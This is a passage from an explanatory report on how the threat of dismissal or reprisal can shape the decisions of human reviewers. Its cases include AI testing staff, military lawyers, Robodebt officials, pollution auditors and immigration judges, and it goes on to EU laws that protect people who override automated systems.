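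The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. An informal arrangement is harder to examine than a formal one because the staff still answer to the Commerce Department on paper.

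Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the centre's findings might now be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. None of these accounts includes an example of officials changing a finding or staff clearing a model out of fear.

The centre was not independent before, because it belonged to a department run by a member of the president's cabinet. Some people argue that being closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. More money could help it find more dangers, and prominence could make the government more likely to act on them.

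An invented example shows that the argument has some force. Suppose staff report 90 per cent of the dangers they find, and the government acts on 30 per cent of those reports. It then deals with 27 per cent of the dangers found. If being closer to the president raised the share of reports acted on to 70 per cent, the government would deal with just as many dangers even if staff suppressed more than half of what they found and reported only about 39 per cent.

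Political pressure would probably be strongest against findings that threatened an important release or embarrassed the president. Staff at a reviewing agency might report nine minor dangers and still keep quiet about the most serious one. While most of the agency's findings stay secret, nobody outside it could tell how many it had suppressed.

### Military lawyers and the choice of targets

The US armed forces have thousands of uniformed lawyers, called judge advocates or JAGs, who advise commanders on whether an order is lawful. Some advise on the law of armed conflict, which limits whom and what a force may attack. The commander makes the decision, so a lawyer who objects to a strike depends on the commander to listen.

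In February 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Lieutenant Generals Joe Berger and Charles Plummer. He told reporters he did so because he saw them as potential "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander-in-chief."

*How the Pentagon sidelined lawyers while testing the legal limits*, by CNN's Bertrand, describes the events before Berger's firing, mostly from interviews with unnamed sources. In January, Berger expressed doubts about using Texas National Guard soldiers for immigration enforcement, and the department's acting general counsel told him to stop meddling in state affairs. In early February, Berger's office asked whether mass dismissals of recently hired staff were legal. On 14 February, a right-wing social media account accused Berger of defying Hegseth's ban on diversity programmes, which the Army denied. Hegseth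 fired him a week later.

This sequence suggests a reprisal for legal advice but doesn't prove one. Hegseth had criticised military lawyers in a book the year before, so he may have intended to replace the leadership whatever Berger said. His stated reason is in one way more intimidating than a punishment for a particular opinion, because a lawyer can look like a potential roadblock before objecting to anything and so has a reason to avoid that reputation from the start.

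Hegseth also lowered the rank of the top legal posts from three stars to two. According to a former senior official and another person familiar with the interviews, his staff asked candidates for Berger's and Plummer's jobs what they thought of Biden's policies on COVID-19 vaccines and transgender troops. If so, the department was selecting for agreement as well as punishing dissent. Hegseth planned to lend up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. *Pentagon’s use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed* (Novelly, 2026) reports bipartisan support for a provision in a defence bill to investigate such assignments.

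Bertrand interviewed more than a dozen current and former defence officials, including four serving military lawyers. Two of the lawyers said they had become nervous about giving independent legal opinions because they might be fired. "No JAG is trying to rock the boat or get noticed," an Army lawyer said. But another said that military lawyers needed reining in, because they had abused their closeness to commanders and should not act as a "shadow command". Bertrand's sources also said that some Pentagon lawyers had raised legal concerns about the strikes on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. The Pentagon categorically denied that any of its lawyers with knowledge of the strikes had done so, and says that its internal checks give those involved in operations the opportunity to disagree.

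Two nervous lawyers are too few to show how common such fear is. A simple count of dismissals, though, would understate the risk. Two firings among thousands of lawyers look negligible, but *R* depends on what happens to people who object. If 20 senior lawyers (an invented number) had openly questioned the new leadership's plans and the leadership had fired two of them for it, the chance of dismissal for objecting would have been one in ten.

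#### AI-assisted targeting

These lawyers matter to human review of AI because software increasingly helps find and recommend targets. In September 2026 witnesses discussed the practice before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of US House members. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as Military Times reports. She questioned whether a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and intervene in time.

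The witnesses were mainly concerned with time, information and authority, not reprisal. Their evidence therefore doesn't show that people are approving targets out of fear, but it does explain why a frightened adviser would be a greater problem when reviews are fast. Like the advisers in Poland's job centres, a lawyer with only minutes for each case doesn't have time to prepare an argument that would protect her if she objects.

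The Pentagon has also lost some of the people who would notice mistakes afterwards. In 2022 it set up a programme to reduce civilian harm. In May 2026, according to Military Times, the department's inspector general found that the programme had lost staff or had them reassigned, that funding for its data platform had ended, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Federal law still requires the department to run a centre for the protection of civilians. The findings do not establish that officials meant to punish anyone in the programme.

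On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a cruise missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials. US military investigators said American forces had probably carried out the strike, but the Pentagon has not released their findings. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had helped identify the school as a target. That question has not been settled publicly, and the law on annual civilian casualty reports does not specifically require the Pentagon to say whether AI contributed to an incident.

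The firings happened, and some lawyers say they are afraid to speak, but no source shows that anyone approved a particular AI-assisted strike out of fear. It is an inference that this fear has changed advice on AI-recommended targets, and the records that could confirm or refute it are secret or do not exist.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that demanded money from welfare recipients whose reported incomes didn't match their tax records, is much better documented. A Royal Commission with the power to compel evidence investigated it and reported in July 2023.

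The underlying fault was in the arithmetic. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for much longer periods, and the software spread those totals evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. If the tax record covered the whole year, the software would assign her an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It would then calculate a debt she didn't owe.

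Before the scheme, compliance officers checked a selection of about 20,000 of these mismatches a year and could ask employers for pay records. The online system introduced in 2016 removed most of that work, and at its height the department sent about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients now had to show that the figures were wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they did not reply, the software could average their income and raise a debt without any official examining the case.

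Staff could still recalculate a debt if the person supplied evidence, and people could ask for an internal review or appeal to a tribunal. But these human checks depended on someone challenging the debt, and many recipients did not know how it had been calculated.

The Commission's account therefore differs from the European Data Protection Supervisor's shorter one, in which staff formally validated the notices and could in theory override them. The shorter account fits the manual work of 2015, and some of the later work, better than the online system of 2016. The difference affects the remedy, because protecting reviewers from reprisal is useless when the software raises a debt that nobody reviews.

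#### What happened to the warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging did not fit the law. Early the next year Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister, received a briefing that the plan might need new legislation, but the version that went to cabinet stated that none was needed.

The Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the cabinet proposal was misleading and "chose to stay silent", aware that Morrison wanted to pursue the plan. Campbell had described the omission as an oversight. The Commission also found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.

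Staff lower down objected too. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers that her department was raising debts people did not owe. They did not act on the warning. In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. Social Services never had the advice finalised, and the practice continued for another 15 months.

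Even the tribunal had little effect. In 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, the rulings set no precedent and few people heard of them. The government did not renew Carney's appointment when it ended that year, though nobody has established that his rulings were the reason.

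The Commission found stronger evidence of ignored warnings than of punishment. It criticised "the lengths to which public servants were prepared to go to oblige ministers", but their motives could have been ambition or loyalty as well as fear. In the clearest case of a public attack, which did not target a reviewer, the Commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, had used information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism of the scheme. It called this an abuse of power. Tudge disputes the finding.

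In November 2019, after the government's top legal adviser had found averaging unlawful, the department stopped relying on it. The following month Morrison, by then prime minister, announced a merger in which the department's head, Renée Leon, lost her post. Four other department heads lost theirs at the same time, so this is weak evidence of a reprisal, but it shows how hard it is to tell a reorganisation from a punishment.

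Punishment for going along with the scheme came much later. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell and Leon, had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Keeping quiet looks safer because an official who displeases a minister may suffer for it the same month, while an inquiry into one who stays silent may come years later or never.

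### Should elected leaders not control their officials?

Protecting officials from politicians makes them less accountable to voters, who can remove a president for testing AI too strictly or too laxly but can't remove a tester. Officials also have their own interests and opinions. If nobody elected can dismiss them, they may obstruct a policy that the public voted for and claim to be protecting safety. Trump made a similar complaint about rules in May 2026, when he postponed the executive order on testing because he thought it "could've been a blocker". Judging whether delay will help China is part of a president's job.

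The usual reply distinguishes general policy from individual findings. Elected leaders may decide how much risk is acceptable, which models the government tests, and how much it spends on testing. But whether a particular model helped a tester design a pathogen is a question of fact, and elected leaders have no authority to change the answer. Similarly, a minister may raise the speed limit but may not tell the police what speed to record for a friend's car.

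Robodebt supports this reply. Parliament had made benefits depend on fortnightly income, and ministers could have asked it to change the law. Because officials kept quiet about the legal problem, the scheme went ahead without Parliament's consent and the cabinet was misinformed. Officials who are free to give unwelcome advice can make elected government work better. Leaders may still overrule the advice, but they then do so knowingly and can answer for the decision.

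The distinction works less well for a veto than for a finding. Refusing to release a model requires judging how much danger is too much, which is partly a political question. If the law sets a definite threshold, a reviewer can apply it much as an engineer applies a load limit. If the law forbids only "unacceptable" risk, the reviewer is making policy, and the case for political control is stronger. So a government that wants independent reviewers has to give them fairly exact standards.

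Politicians can also use a general rule to influence a single case, by changing a threshold just after a favoured company's model has failed to meet it. A rule is more credible as policy if the government publishes it before the results are known and applies it to everyone. The reported order to the American testing centre to stop publishing was general in form, but the public learned of it only through unnamed sources. Outsiders also cannot judge the testing framework by this standard while it remains secret.

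### What protects American officials from removal

Under US law, a president's power to remove someone depends mostly on the kind of post that person holds, not on whether the person sets policy or makes findings.

Members of some commissions have had the strongest protection. A 1914 law lets a president remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without alleging any of those faults. A lower court ordered her reinstatement. That September the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the president keep her out while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*, and agreed to examine whether such limits are constitutional. It heard arguments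 in December.

Even that interim ruling matters to a reviewer, because an official who might win in court after a year or more still loses the post in the meantime, along with any chance to block what the president wanted done. If the Constitution lets presidents dismiss such commissioners at will, Congress can't make an AI regulator independent of the president merely by copying the Federal Trade Commission's design.

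Most career civil servants have a different kind of protection. To dismiss one who has completed probation, an agency normally has to give notice and reasons, and the employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for the federal workforce, completed a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career posts that influence policy. Employees in this category lose both the dismissal procedures and the right to appeal to the board. The office expected it to cover about 50,000 posts, or 2 per cent of the workforce.

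The office again appeals to democratic accountability, arguing that agencies need to be able to remove staff who perform badly or obstruct lawful policies. The rule also prohibits dismissals for political loyalty, but it leaves much of the enforcement to the agencies themselves. Only the president can place posts in the category. An AI tester who only measures what models can do seems a poor fit for it. A tester who also helps write the standards might qualify, and it would then be easier to dismiss her for an unwelcome measurement.

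Military lawyers have a protection that comes closer to separating policy from findings. Federal law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with the ability of the services' top lawyers to give independent legal advice, but Hegseth still fired two of them. The law protects their advice while they hold the post but doesn't guarantee how long they will keep it.

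## What studies of auditors and judges show

Nobody has proved that fear changed a decision at naviHealth, at the American testing centre or among the military lawyers. Researchers would have to compare similar reviewers with and without a threat to find out, and few studies of AI oversight do this. Economists and political scientists have made that comparison with pollution auditors and judges, whose behaviour is the best available guide to how a threatened reviewer of AI systems might act.

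### The nearest experiments with AI

In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), researchers told one of two groups of participants that a member of the research team would review how they used an AI's recommendations. Both groups earned money only for doing the task well. The group under review followed the AI less often and got fewer answers right.

These people rejected good advice, presumably because they thought relying on a machine would look bad. A reviewer whose employer wants approvals is under pressure to accept bad advice, so whether being observed makes people accept or reject advice probably depends on what they think the observer wants.

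*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested whether a bonus would make raters more accurate. Raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80 per cent right. The bonus did not raise their overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance. They may already have been trying hard, in which case money could not help them see the errors they were missing. No one in either experiment faced a threat of reprisal.

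### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported unfavorable results could expect to lose the client. Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable, even though the regulator could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

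Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For two years from 2009, 240 plants carried on as before. The researchers randomly selected the other 233 for a package of four changes:

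- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900 at the time.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, chosen at random.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

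Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of the plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the pollution coming out of the chimneys and drains.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from boilers. In the repeat readings, 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were inventing readings that met the limit but were not low enough to stand out. Some auditors probably took no measurements, since plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000.

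Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of the repeat readings at these plants were within the legal limit, but auditors reported about 85 per cent as compliant. The package cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent.

The data largely rule out the explanation that more honest firms joined the new scheme. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system, which changed who hired them and made it possible that someone would check their work.

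Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group increase the estimated effect, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Still, pollution fell because the regulator was known to act on bad reports. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants. Ofqual's advisers had no such backing, and their employer could ignore them.

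#### Independence or re-checking?

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from independence, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and doubted that some would work alone. A fixed fee achieves little if the factory can still shop around for a lenient auditor. If repeat readings are the only change, the auditor still has a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

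In the earlier model, taking the choice of auditor away from the factory lowers *R*, while re-checking raises *M* by making a false approval worse for the auditor. Either change makes her more willing to report a violation.

Two comparisons in the trial suggest that re-checking and rewards, as well as independence, account for some of the 80 per cent. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked also became more accurate, even at plants that still chose and paid them. Neither comparison was randomised, and Duflo and colleagues call the second tentative.

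### Judges who face re-election

Trial judges in 39 American states periodically stand for re-election, so they know when they could lose their jobs. Huber and Gordon (2004) argue in *Accountability and Coercion* that voters know little about sentencing but notice a sentence that seems too light more readily than one that seems too heavy. A single publicised case can decide whether a judge is re-elected. If this is right, judges who want to stay in office will sentence more harshly as the vote approaches.

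Huber and Gordon found this pattern in 22,095 criminal cases from Pennsylvania in the 1990s. They attribute between 1,818 and 2,705 years of imprisonment to the approach of elections. That averages about 30 to 45 days per defendant across all the cases.

In *Crime, punishment, and politics*, Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013) examined sentences for serious crimes in Washington State between 1995 and 2006. Sentences were about 10 per cent longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning, which would add six months to a five-year sentence. Judges may depart from the state's sentencing guidelines, and much of the difference came from upward departures, which became 50 per cent more common over the cycle.

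Both studies rely on the election calendar rather than random assignment, since the date of a judge's next election has nothing to do with what a particular defendant did. If the mix of cases stays the same, longer sentences near an election suggest that the election caused them. In Washington, the elections in the data fell in 1996, 2000 and 2004, which were also presidential election years, so anything else that follows a four-year cycle could produce a similar pattern. Berdejó and Yuchtman ran falsification tests, which look for the effect where elections could not have caused it, to help distinguish between these explanations.

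In a later paper, *Judicial Decision Making*, Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015) also used sentencing data from Pennsylvania. They found evidence that, before an election, judges with a record of light sentences become harsher and judges with a record of severe ones become more lenient. If that is right, judges are guarding against whichever criticism they are most open to, and the pressure does not always push them towards severity.

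Dippel and Poyker collected data on criminal sentences from ten states for *How Common Are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing*. They found electoral cycles in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina but not in the other seven, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Elections Make Judges Less 'Tough-on-Crime' Than Previously Thought*. Competition seems to explain the difference, as judges gave harsher sentences when they faced a serious contest for their seats. A judge without a credible opponent could lose her job at the next election but has little reason to expect it, so her *R* is low.

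Two people who commit the same crime a few years apart should not get different sentences because one of them is sentenced shortly before the judge's election. These results don't show that the longer sentences were wrong, since voters may want more severity and are entitled to elect judges who provide it.

### Immigration judges

American immigration judges are closer to officials who review an AI system's output for a government. They decide whether foreigners may stay in the country, for example by granting asylum, which protects people from persecution. Although the law requires them to exercise independent judgment, they work for the Justice Department, which can dismiss them. When the government wants deportations, a judge who grants asylum goes against her employer's wishes.

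#### The quota of 2018

In October 2018 the first Trump administration tied immigration judges' performance ratings to completing many cases a year and having few decisions reversed on appeal. The targets did not mention deportation. In *How the Trump Administration's Quota Policy Transformed Immigration Judging*, Boyd, Blasingame and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of thousands of decisions and found that the policy led judges to rule against immigrants more often, and that the judges previously least inclined to order removal changed the most.

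Earlier presidents had tried to control these judges and failed. Boyd and colleagues attribute the difference to a credible threat to the judges' jobs and promotions. A speed target can therefore change what people decide as well as how fast they decide, especially when everyone knows which result the employer prefers. However, comparing decisions before and after a national policy provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because other things may change at the same time.

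#### Dismissals since 2025

The second Trump administration has gone much further. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), from a nonpartisan project that analyses government records, counts 279 judges who were fired or resigned in the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. That is 38 per cent of the 735 serving in September 2024. Under Biden, about 5 per cent left each year. EOIR (2026), the agency that runs the courts, also announced in October that it had hired more than 300 permanent judges in a year, a record.

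By April 2026 the Trump administration had dismissed more than 100 immigration judges, according to The New York Times' *Immigration judges are purged as Trump speeds deportations*. The dismissed judges had granted asylum to 46 per cent of applicants during Trump's second term. Those who remained granted it to 15 per cent, and the new appointees to about 6 per cent.

GBH (2026) reported that the agency denied that dismissals were related to particular cases and said it evaluates judges on qualities such as impartiality, productivity and adherence to the law. But three dismissed judges told Government Executive (2025) that the department gave no cause and that they had received the highest possible performance ratings. The White House, however, presented the replacement of "activist judges" as an achievement in a statement described in *US asylum rates plunge to 7% under Trump, 'activist'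 judges replaced* (Singh, 2026). The statement doesn't establish why any one judge was dismissed, but it makes it hard to believe that grant rates were irrelevant.

Christopher Day, an Army Reserve lawyer, began work as a temporary immigration judge in Virginia in late October 2025, and the department dismissed him around 2 December. Goodman (2025), in *Military lawyer swiftly fired after defying Trump deportation push*, reports that Day concluded 11 cases in November and let the migrant stay in six of them. The reason for the dismissal is unclear, because Day did not comment and the department declined to discuss it. Eleven cases are too few to show how generous a judge is. If Day happened to be assigned a run of strong claims, all six decisions could have been correct, and dismissing him for how often he let migrants stay would have punished him for the cases he was given.

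Day later sent Congress a whistleblower letter, which The New York Times obtained. He alleged that Daren Margolin, then head of the courts, had assured new judges of their "judicial autonomy" while telling them that the agency had fired almost 100 judges and was watching new ones very carefully. The Justice Department did not comment on that allegation. If Margolin said this, he made dismissal seem likely without having to tell anyone how to rule.

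CBS News' *Fired immigration court judge shares concerns about enforcement of nation's laws* reports that Brea Burgie released a well-known critic of the president on bond in late 2025. The first Trump administration had appointed her, and she had signed thousands of deportation orders. A spokesperson for the immigration police publicly called her "an activist judge". The department dismissed her the following June, but because several months had passed, there may have been other reasons. Some dismissed judges are contesting their removal. Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, reported on 4 December that one such lawsuit could go ahead.

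#### Did the remaining judges change?

TRAC found that judges granted 5.5 per cent of asylum claims in June 2026, compared with 32 per cent at the end of Biden's presidency. If fear caused part of that fall, we would expect the judges who kept their jobs to be granting a smaller share of claims than they did before.

TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three quarters denied a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. Because TRAC compared the same judges over time, the arrival of stricter judges can't explain the change.

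Replacement still accounts for part of the national fall. The dismissed judges made up about 13 per cent of those in post when Trump returned. If they had stayed, decided 13 per cent of the cases and granted asylum in 46 per cent of those, they and the remaining judges together would have granted about 19 per cent instead of 15. The dismissals alone took about 4 points off the rate, and the new judges lowered it further. By fiscal 2026, 322 of the 743 judges deciding asylum cases had served before Trump took office.

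Timing is a more serious problem for the view that fear caused the decline. TRAC's comparison starts in 2021, and grant rates began falling about four years ago, well before the dismissals. The national rate had already dropped from over 50 per cent to 32 per cent by the time Biden left office. Roughly two fifths of the total decline therefore came too early for the dismissals to have caused it, and the 130 judges may have followed the same trend.

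The cases may also have changed. The administration argues that many people who arrived under Biden had no legitimate claim to asylum. The New York Times found that rulings against these arrivals explained only part of the decline. Judges also became stricter with people who had come earlier, and broad declines remained after reporters adjusted for date of entry, nationality and detention status. The adjustment probably misses some differences, such as the strength of the evidence in each case.

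New law is the hardest explanation to rule out. Immigration judges have to follow the published decisions of the Board of Immigration Appeals, which is also part of the Justice Department. NPR's *An immigration court few have heard of is quietly shaping policy* (2026) reports that the administration cut the board by nearly half and filled it with Trump's appointees, and that its decisions now significantly narrow the relief available to immigrants. A judge who denies a claim she would have granted in 2024 may be applying the new precedent. In that case she might dislike the result, but she would not be suppressing a refusal, because she would not think the denial was wrong under the current rules. Romo (2026), in *Trump effectively ended asylum*, blames a combination of new legal manoeuvres, mass firings and a ban on asylum.

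The direct evidence of fear comes from interviews. More than two dozen judges who have served in Trump's second term told The New York Times that they felt steady pressure to order deportations and thought they could be fired if they did not. Holly D'Andrea, who heads the judges' union and was appointed by the first Trump administration, described the judges as "looking over our shoulders". These statements show that many judges thought granting claims put their jobs at risk, but not how many claims they denied for that reason.

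Fear probably made some of the remaining judges stricter, given the interviews and the effect of the much milder threat in 2018. But no figure in these sources separates the effect of fear from that of the new precedents. A better test would compare judges who applied the same law at the same time, but some of whom had more reason than others to expect dismissal, for example because the department had just fired colleagues in their court.

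### How far the findings transfer

There is fairly good evidence that reviewers tend to move towards a particular result when somebody who controls their job or income is known to want it, and more so when the threat is credible. The evidence on the size of this effect is much weaker. A Gujarat auditor who takes a sample can see whether the plant exceeds the limit, but someone checking an AI system may not notice the error. An organisation should therefore not expect protection from reprisal to cut its missed errors by 80 per cent.

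Officials have monitored how often each immigration judge grants asylum, according to The New York Times, and one serving judge described having to tell a supervisor about every grant of bond. As in Poland's job centres, only the unwelcome decision required extra work. Any employer that logs overrides of an AI system can compile similar statistics on each reviewer.

| Study | What varied | What it measured | What carries over to AI review | What does not |
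|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | Who chose and paid the auditor, together with re-checks and pay for accuracy | False reports of compliance; pollution | Changing the incentives can make the same firms report more truthfully | The size of the effect; auditors took physical readings, and a repeat reading could show who was right |
| Huber and Gordon; Berdejó and Yuchtman | Time until the judge's next election | Length of criminal sentences | Reviewers adjust to a threat as it comes closer, even without an order | Voters react to publicised cases, while an employer can watch every decision |
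| Dippel and Poyker | The state, and how competitive its judicial elections were | Whether sentences became harsher near elections | A formal power to remove someone matters less when nobody expects its use | How to measure an employer's willingness to use that power |
| Boyd and colleagues | Performance ratings before and after the 2018 quota | Rulings for or against immigrants | A target that never mentions the result can still change it | Judges hear evidence and arguments from both sides; many AI reviewers see only a file and a recommendation |
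| TRAC and The New York Times | Nothing under the researchers' control; dismissals, law, cases and staff all changed | Asylum decisions by remaining, dismissed and new judges | An employer can change results by replacing reviewers as well as by frightening them | Any estimate of the effect of fear alone |
| *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* | Whether participants expected a researcher to review their use of AI | Use of the AI's advice; correct answers | Being watched can change how people use a machine's advice | The direction of the change, and any effect of losing a job |

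## Laws that protect the person who overrides a system

If reviewers refuse less often when they can be fired for it, one remedy is to make punishing them for refusing illegal. Few laws do this. The clearest one protects people who oversee the software that manages couriers and taxi drivers.

### The rule for platform work

Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use software to hand out jobs, set pay and suspend workers' accounts. The EU's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) requires them to have enough people overseeing these decisions. Under Article 10(2), those people must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including authority to override the software. The article also gives them "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they do this work.

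This wording covers most of the reprisals described so far, and probably also covers an employer who lets someone's contract expire instead of dismissing them. The protection does not depend on whether the override was correct.

It is less clear who counts as an overseer. Article 10(2) protects only those whom the platform has put in charge of "oversight and evaluation". Article 11 lets a courier discuss a decision with a contact person, who must also have competence, training and authority, but it contains no rule on dismissal. Article 10(5) requires a human being to take any decision to close or suspend an account, but it contains no rule protecting that person. A platform could therefore argue that the protection covers only the few people who write the evaluation required every two years, not the many who deal with suspensions every day. A court might well reject that argument, because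 the oversight in Article 10 concerns the effects of individual decisions.

The directive also gives overseers weaker remedies than it gives couriers. If a platform drops a courier for using rights under the directive, the courier can demand written reasons. Once the courier establishes facts that suggest a reprisal, the platform must generally prove it had another reason. The courier also has a right to compensation. These provisions apply only to "persons performing platform work", meaning couriers and drivers, so they don't cover the office employee who checks the software. She has to rely on her country's employment law to get her job back.

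Two other provisions may give her some help. In proceedings about the directive, a court can order the platform to disclose evidence, such as emails in which managers complain about her overrides. Authorities can also fine a platform for infringing Article 10, up to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) ceiling of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the overseer would not receive any of the fine. The data protection authorities also enforce the article only "as far as data-protection matters are concerned", and a platform could argue that dismissing an employee isn't a data-protection matter.

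#### Four countries on time

An EU directive requires governments to pass laws, and until they do, an employee generally can't use it to sue a private employer. The deadline for the Platform Work Directive was 2 December 2026, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a report by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

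In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but this is slow. Human Rights Watch notes that the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over an earlier directive on whistleblowers. That was more than three years after the deadline.

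Most of the public argument has been about whether couriers are employees. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that unions fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour laws. The Commission's statement on the day of the deadline, as summarised in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, mentions a worker's access to human review but not protection for the person who carries it out. Even in a country that met the deadline, the new law may give a dismissed overseer no claim of her own.

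### Could "authority" in the AI Act include protection?

The EU's AI Act covers far more reviewers, including those who check software for recruitment and credit. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It doesn't mention dismissal or discipline.

One could argue that the AI Act implicitly protects the person who overrides a system, because an employee who will lose her job for using a power has little practical authority. EU courts often interpret a law in light of its purpose, and the Act's purpose here is effective oversight. This reading also draws support from the European Data Protection Supervisor's view that operators can override a system only if they don't fear the consequences.

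The wording of other EU laws is a strong argument against reading job protection into the AI Act's terms "authority" and "support". The European Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and the Platform Work Directive that October. Both laws require the people overseeing these systems to have "competence, training and authority", but the directive then adds a sentence protecting them from dismissal, which would be unnecessary if authority already included job protection. Article 38(2) of the GDPR requires organisations to support their data protection officers by giving them resources, training and access to data, and the next paragraph separately protects the officers from dismissal. Article 26(3) of the AI Act also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources for oversight.

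Article 26(2) therefore probably doesn't forbid the dismissal itself, but a dismissal could be evidence of a breach. If a company had dismissed three recruiters in a row for correcting the software's rankings, a regulator could reasonably conclude that the fourth had no real authority. It could then fine the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its turnover, but the fine wouldn't get the three dismissed recruiters their jobs back.

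The AI Act lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. A government that wants to protect these reviewers could therefore try to copy the sentence from the Platform Work Directive into its employment law.

### What happened to data protection officers

The EU's GDPR protects one kind of employee whose job is to tell the employer unwelcome things. It requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the law and monitors whether the organisation obeys it. Article 38(3) forbids the employer to instruct the officer on how to carry out these tasks, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer must also report directly to the highest level of management. However, the officer cannot veto decisions, as many less protected reviewers of AI systems can.

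The protection in Article 38(3) depends on the employer's motive, so employers have an incentive to give a different reason. German law goes further by allowing an organisation that is legally required to have an officer to end the appointment or the officer's employment only for "just cause", meaning a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. The officer keeps this protection against dismissal for a year after leaving the role, which makes it harder for an employer to wait a few months and then retaliate.

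In *Leistritz* (2022), the Court of Justice considered whether Germany may protect data protection officers from dismissals unrelated to their tasks. The engineering company Leistritz had dismissed an in-house lawyer who was also its data protection officer, saying it was reorganising and planned to buy in legal and data protection services. The German courts did not accept that as just cause. Leistritz argued that EU law protects officers only from dismissal for doing their job, and that Germany could not add to this. The Court ruled that a country may give officers the wider protection, as long as an employer can still remove one who lacks the necessary professional qualities or fails to do the job properly.

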